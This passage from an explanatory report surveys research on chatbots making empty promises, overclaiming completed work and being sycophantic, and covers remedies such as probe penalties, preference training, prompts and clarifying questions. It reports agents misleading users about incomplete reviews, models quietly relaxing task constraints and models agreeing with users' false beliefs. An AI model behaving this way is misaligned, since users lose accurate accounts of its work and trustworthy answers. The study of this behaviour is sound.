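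Empty promises and overclaiming can also occur together. In Smyth and colleagues' study, eight of the 200 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models ended without a review. Some of these ended with a message that the work was still under way, like the one the TechRadar editor got from ChatGPT. The researchers reran all eight and used the complete reviews, so the main figures don't include these failures.

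### Promises too vague to check

"I'll keep an eye on it" names no time, event or result, so the user can never say exactly when the chatbot has failed, as they could with "I'll remind you at nine". Tang and colleagues still count it as a promise, because it implies that the chatbot will do something later. The promise is empty if the chatbot won't run again, but harder to judge if the chatbot has a scheduler. Their test checks only whether the model called a suitable tool and doesn't compare the details of the call with the promise. Scheduling a single check for next month would therefore pass, although the user probably expected more frequent checks.

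Vague promises may also last longer because they draw fewer complaints. Someone who misses a rent payment knows the reminder didn't come, but someone told that the chatbot is keeping an eye on a problem may never learn that it did nothing.

Chatbots can make empty promises even when the request is specific. The TechRadar editor had supplied the photographs and asked for a particular kind of file, and ChatGPT still promised work that it couldn't do. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether vague requests make such promises more likely. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues varied how vague the request was. Tang and colleagues removed requests that never specified what should happen, and the review tasks had a fixed wording and a known set of files.

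Redwood Research's essay comes closest to linking overclaiming to vague requests, since Greenblatt saw it most on large tasks with "fuzzy specifications". He also found that models given hard tasks with fuzzy constraints often relaxed the constraints, sometimes without saying so. But those tasks were long and difficult as well as vague, so any of these features could have caused the behaviour.

Vague requests might reduce the measured rate of overclaiming while making reports less reliable. When a user asks an agent to read all 240 proofs, a claim to have read them is false if the agent left even one unopened. If the user instead asks it to "look over the proofs", an agent that opened only a handful can report that it looked them over, and the report is hard to call false. The user may be just as misled about how much work the agent did. An experiment would therefore need to measure both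 whether the report is true and what users believe after reading it. It could give agents the same files with each request, and test promises by comparing "Tell me when the test run finishes" with "Keep an eye on the test run".

### Who answers for a chatbot's assurance

In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer had relied on a chatbot's assurance. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel, according to another page of its website.

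Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts.

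The chatbot in that case misstated a company rule. An empty promise is slightly different because it concerns the future, but "a colleague will call you today" also implies that someone has arranged a call. When Tang and colleagues gave models without tools the role of a utility company's support agent, 27.3% of the models' promises depended on someone else acting, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A customer who waits for the call and misses a deadline could have a claim much like Moffatt's.

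In a later American defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had generated a false claim for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled as it did partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and spent money because of its answer.

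Neither case settles what happens when someone relies on a general-purpose chatbot's promise about its own work. OpenAI could point to its warnings and help pages, but Air Canada also had the correct rule elsewhere on its website and still lost. Proving a loss may be the greater obstacle for the user. Moffatt could calculate the difference between two fares, whereas the Reddit user had mainly lost 16 days waiting for the children's book.

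## What reduces the behaviour and what each remedy costs

Small models made far fewer empty promises when Tang and colleagues gave them an instruction card, but they also refused more often to set reminders that they could have set. Similarly, training a model to resist pressure may reduce sycophancy but also make it resist good evidence, and telling a model to ask questions instead of guessing may lead it to ask about requests that were already clear.

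Each remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If rewarding agreement causes sycophancy, removing the reward should reduce it. If models can detect gaps but have no incentive to mention them, instructing them to do so may be enough.

### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues calculated how large a penalty on agreement would need to be, but did not train a model with one. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a simpler penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward.

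Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and an honest one 1.8, and the probe scores them +1 and −1. Subtracting 0.2 times the probe score lowers the flattering answer's reward to 1.8 and raises the honest one's to 2.0, so the honest answer now has the higher reward.

In the test, a model commented on each of 300 poems when the user gave no opinion, said they liked it and said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The reward model picked the best of up to 32 candidate comments. With the ordinary reward, the user's opinion influenced the comments more as the number of candidates grew, but with the penalty it influenced them less.

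This supports the claim that the reward itself favours sycophancy, but not that human raters caused the bias, because the reward model was trained on both human and synthetic preferences. The test also provides little evidence about side effects, because Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished answers instead of training the chatbot, and they did not measure its other abilities. Feedback on a poem has no correct answer, so the test could not show whether a penalty would make the model reject correct answers. Fein and colleagues used questions with correct answers, and their attempt to remove the bias also reduced agreement with users who were right. Shapira and colleagues think it is fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector, but harder to determine whether a model can keep the other benefits of preference training.

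Developers can also change the training examples. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment in which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on synthetic examples whose right answers did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language-processing research, the subject of the examples. It did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy, so the models had not learned a general rule.

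### When a model should change its mind

A model that never changed its answer would pass any test of resistance to pressure, so Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of change separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

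Before any extra training, three of the four open models gave up 50% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, while Qwen3 8B gave up 17%. After reading a note containing evidence, the four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers, compared with 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. A general tendency to agree with the user does not explain why the evidence was less persuasive when it came from the user.

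Ma and colleagues then trained the models by direct preference optimisation, using some pairs of answers that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure and others that rewarded accepting evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A good remedy lowers the rate of giving in and raises the rate of correction.

| Questions | Gave in, trained to resist pressure | Corrected itself, trained to resist pressure | Gave in, trained on both | Corrected itself, trained on both |
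|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model to resist pressure worked, but it also made the model much worse at using evidence on two of the four sets. Training on both kinds of pair avoided most of that loss, but the model then gave in to pressure more often than before on mathematical reasoning.

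Training to resist pressure made models give in less often in 12 of 16 cases, which covered four models and four sets of questions. By the researchers' count, it also made the models worse at using evidence in nine of those 12 cases, though sometimes only slightly. The four cases without a reduction were all Qwen3 8B, which gave in more often on every set. Qwen3 had been the most resistant model before training, so this remedy may be least useful for models that already resist pressure well. Training on both kinds of pair failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 cases.

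Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components of the model contributed to both good and bad revisions of its answers. Training that makes a model less ready to revise its answers can therefore affect both. The researchers tried to alter only the internal activity that the two did not share, but the gains were modest and varied from model to model.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites another analysis in which suppressing sycophancy inside a model also suppressed agreement with users who were right. Its own experiments suggest that the size of this trade-off depends on how much the model may write before it answers. A model with room to reason can find a real mistake when asked "Are you sure?", even though the question contains no new information. Teaching a model to dismiss such objections could therefore prevent useful corrections. Tests that demand a bare answer may also be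 a poor guide to how the remedy affects a model that reasons first.

Another approach is to reward separate skills separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) scores a model for resisting pressure and for following the evidence it receives, so stubbornness alone would not earn full marks. It also includes an agreement penalty that applies to hedging as well as flattery, which could discourage a model from admitting real uncertainty.

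### Whether warmth makes answers worse

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier manner makes chatbots less accurate. They took chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the new replies, without using raters or a reward model.

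The researchers compared the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages describe the typical effect better.

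These increases are large because the original models made errors on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning alone had damaged the models. They trained three of them on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates fell by as much as 13 points or rose by as much as 3. The warm replies were shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

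Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, that the instruction raised errors by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated wrong beliefs.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion. They argue that a fair control model should be trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 15,870 conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites.

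Accuracy on general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine fell by an average of about 6 points with both the original replies and the warm ones. The warm version did worse in four of the nine comparisons, better in four and the same in one. In these small models, most of the drop seems to have come from the choice of training conversations, whatever their tone.

The two results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. The cold-style control used larger models, which may lose less from fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. They also didn't repeat the test in which warm models accepted users' factual mistakes. Their sycophancy test had little room to show an increase, because the original models already gave sycophantic answers more than 93% of the time. Warmth remains a plausible cause of the errors in the larger models, but part of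 the loss in the smaller models probably comes from the training data.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a model can stay warm without losing accuracy. They built two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. Every reply in the first version was warm, while the second varied the tone by subject, for example direct for mathematics, firm for questions that invited sycophancy and warm for emotional support.

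With these examples, even the uniformly warm models kept their factual accuracy to within about 3 points. But their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A warm model may therefore be less likely to give the right answer even when it can produce it. The models with varied tones scored between 7 and 29 points higher on this test than the warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest difference could be due to chance, though the largest probably isn't.

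Varying the tone raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%. This was the largest improvement from any of the fine-tuning, but about 90% of the answers were still sycophantic.

These experiments weaken the view that models become sycophantic only if raters prefer it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in human writing, so training a model on one brings out the other. If so, a model can become more sycophantic by imitating warm writing, even if no rater has rewarded agreement.

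### Instructions to put accuracy first

An instruction takes fewer resources than training and is easier to withdraw. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions on eight widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model played a user who kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages.

In one illustration, a team lead is frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline, believes the delay was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A good reply points out that lateness doesn't prove intent, and also acknowledges the frustration. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the two separately, using 390 conversations to measure sycophancy and 110 to measure how well the model responded to what the user had shared about their feelings or situation.

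With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but the models then more often ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, poor response to feelings | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, poor response to feelings |
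|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The third prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that received it, without making them colder. But the researchers had adjusted it by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. A shorter accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models worse at responding to feelings.

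These results suggest that current models can resist pressure but often don't by default. The same conversations showed no sign of the stubbornness that Ma and colleagues found after training. With either of the first two prompts, every model revised its view whenever the user supplied good evidence. That is encouraging, although an AI judge made all the assessments. Instructing large models may also have different side effects from further training small ones.

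The researchers designed the conversations to invite sycophancy, and from each pair of candidate scenarios they preferred one that had drawn it from another model, so the failure rates do not describe everyday use. But they tested all eight models on the same scenarios with the same judge, which makes comparisons between the models fairer than comparisons between developers' own tests. Anthropic's figures for Claude, for example, came from its own classifier and its users' conversations, so they cannot be compared with these percentages.

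An instruction against sycophancy can also make a model express uncertainty where it would have answered correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on questions where the user held a wrong belief. A warning against sycophancy reduced errors that matched the user's belief by up to 6.5 percentage points. It also tended to make DeepSeek and Doubao replace more of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty when their reasoning was switched off.

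### Rewarding the whole conversation

None of these remedies gives a model a reason to ask which report the user means. Ordinary preference training judges each reply on its own, but developers can instead reward the outcome of the whole conversation:

1. The model writes several possible first replies to the same request, including guesses and questions.
2. A simulated user, who knows what the request was meant to achieve, continues each conversation to its end.
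3. A program or another model scores the finished work and subtracts something for the user's time and trouble.
4. Training makes the first replies that led to higher scores more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot earns 1 point for finished work on the right report, loses 0.1 for each question it asks, and loses 0.4 if the user has to send back work on the wrong report. If two reports are equally likely, guessing earns 1 point half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.8. Asking earns 0.9, so training favours asking. If one report is 90% likely to be the right one, guessing that report earns an average of 0.96, so training favours guessing.

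The same reward can therefore teach a model when to ask and when not to. With these values, it should ask when the chance of a wrong guess is above 25%. If the penalty for a question were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 2.5% and the model would ask about very small doubts. The developer has to choose this penalty, and won't discover from a patient simulated user that real people find the questions tiresome.

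If the scoring explanation is right, this change should produce more questions where they are useful, even with the same raters and the same starting model. Dai and colleagues successfully trained a small model to identify users' tasks, which shows that the ability can improve. Su and Cardie also describe work by Shridhar and colleagues, who trained models to write clarifying questions and used them to improve later answers. Su and Cardie argue that future training should reward a model for revealing that a request is ambiguous. A fair test would have to count needless questions on clear requests as well as successes on vague ones, since a model could otherwise do well by asking a question every time.

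### Telling the model to ask

Users can tell a chatbot to ask clarifying questions, even though they cannot retrain it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that handle both pictures and text, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o. They gave the models requests with hidden problems, such as a reference to an object that wasn't there or an instruction that nobody could carry out. The models often failed to mention the problem, even when they had the perception and reasoning needed to find it.

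When prompted directly, the models could often detect these problems. As in Su and Cardie's test, inability alone therefore cannot explain why they had not pointed them out. A cautious persona helped, and requiring a clarifying question was especially effective, recovering a substantial part of the lost performance.

Requiring a model to ask a clarifying question every time is a poor rule for ordinary use because many requests are already clear. Letting the model decide when to ask brings back false alarms. GPT-4.1 labelled about half of Su and Cardie's clear questions ambiguous. More than half the items in that set were ambiguous, and if GPT-4.1 had asked a clarifying question each time it reported an ambiguity, about a third of those questions would have been needless. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, the needless share would be about six in seven.

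A model that flags fewer requests as ambiguous would not necessarily do better. GPT-4 raised few false alarms but missed most of the requests that were ambiguous, and if one request in ten were ambiguous, most of its questions would still be unnecessary. Newer models may judge better, but where clear requests greatly outnumber vague ones, even a low rate of false alarms will produce many unnecessary questions.

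Compared with people, the models also too often attributed ambiguity to several people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to missing scope. Missing scope was the most common gap in the researchers' questions that Wen and colleagues collected, so a model told to ask a clarifying question first might ask about the wrong thing.

The wording of the instruction probably matters too. MarTech's *Want better answers from AI?* recommends phrases such as "If anything's unclear, ask me questions first", but doesn't test them. This phrase leaves the model to decide whether anything is unclear, and Herlihy and colleagues found that a similar instruction hardly changed GPT-4's behaviour.

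MarTech also suggests having the model ask questions only for particular kinds of work, such as research. This is sensible if a wrong guess matters most in those tasks. It also suggests having the model list the possible interpretations and wait. When a request has a likely meaning, it would usually be quicker for the model to state its assumption and carry on.

### Rewriting the request

A user can avoid some of these problems by filling the gaps before the chatbot does. The invented request was, "Can you sort out the report and make sure it's fine for Friday?" A fuller version might read:

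> Proofread the attached quarterly sales report. Correct spelling and grammar, and check that the total in every table matches its rows. Don't change any figures. I need it for a meeting on Friday at 10, so do all the work in this reply. List each correction with its page number, and name any pages or tables you didn't check.

The best-supported remedy is to name the report and attach it. Models made more errors when Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from questions, and scored higher when Choi and colleagues added missing context. Both results support saying exactly what a request is about, although neither experiment involved editing a document.

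Good evidence also supports replacing "fine" with a definite standard. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models met requirements less often when prompts left them unstated. But models also missed more requirements when a prompt stated many together, so the user shouldn't list every possible one. The rewrite concentrates on the totals, which a chatbot might otherwise ignore, and leaves out ordinary formatting.

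A user who writes "by Friday" is saying when they need the report, but the phrase can also prompt the chatbot to promise to work on it later. Asking for the work in this reply removes the reason for that promise. Tang and colleagues used an instruction card with a similar aim, but they did not test whether users could get the same result by rewording their own requests.

The request for evidence is the least certain part. Asking generally for an account of the work is clearly not enough, because Smyth and colleagues did this in their prompts and the agents still misled the user in most incomplete reviews. Page numbers let the user check the corrections the chatbot lists, but they don't show whether it read the pages where it reported no mistakes. The user could compare a few totals by hand, or plant an obvious error in a copy and see whether the chatbot finds it.

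These findings come from separate experiments on different tasks, so they don't show how much the full rewrite would help. It also takes longer to write than the original, and the user has to know what would make the report acceptable. Someone who doesn't know that the totals need checking can't ask for them to be checked. A chatbot that asked "Who will read it, and what will they use it for?" would help that person more than advice to write a better prompt.
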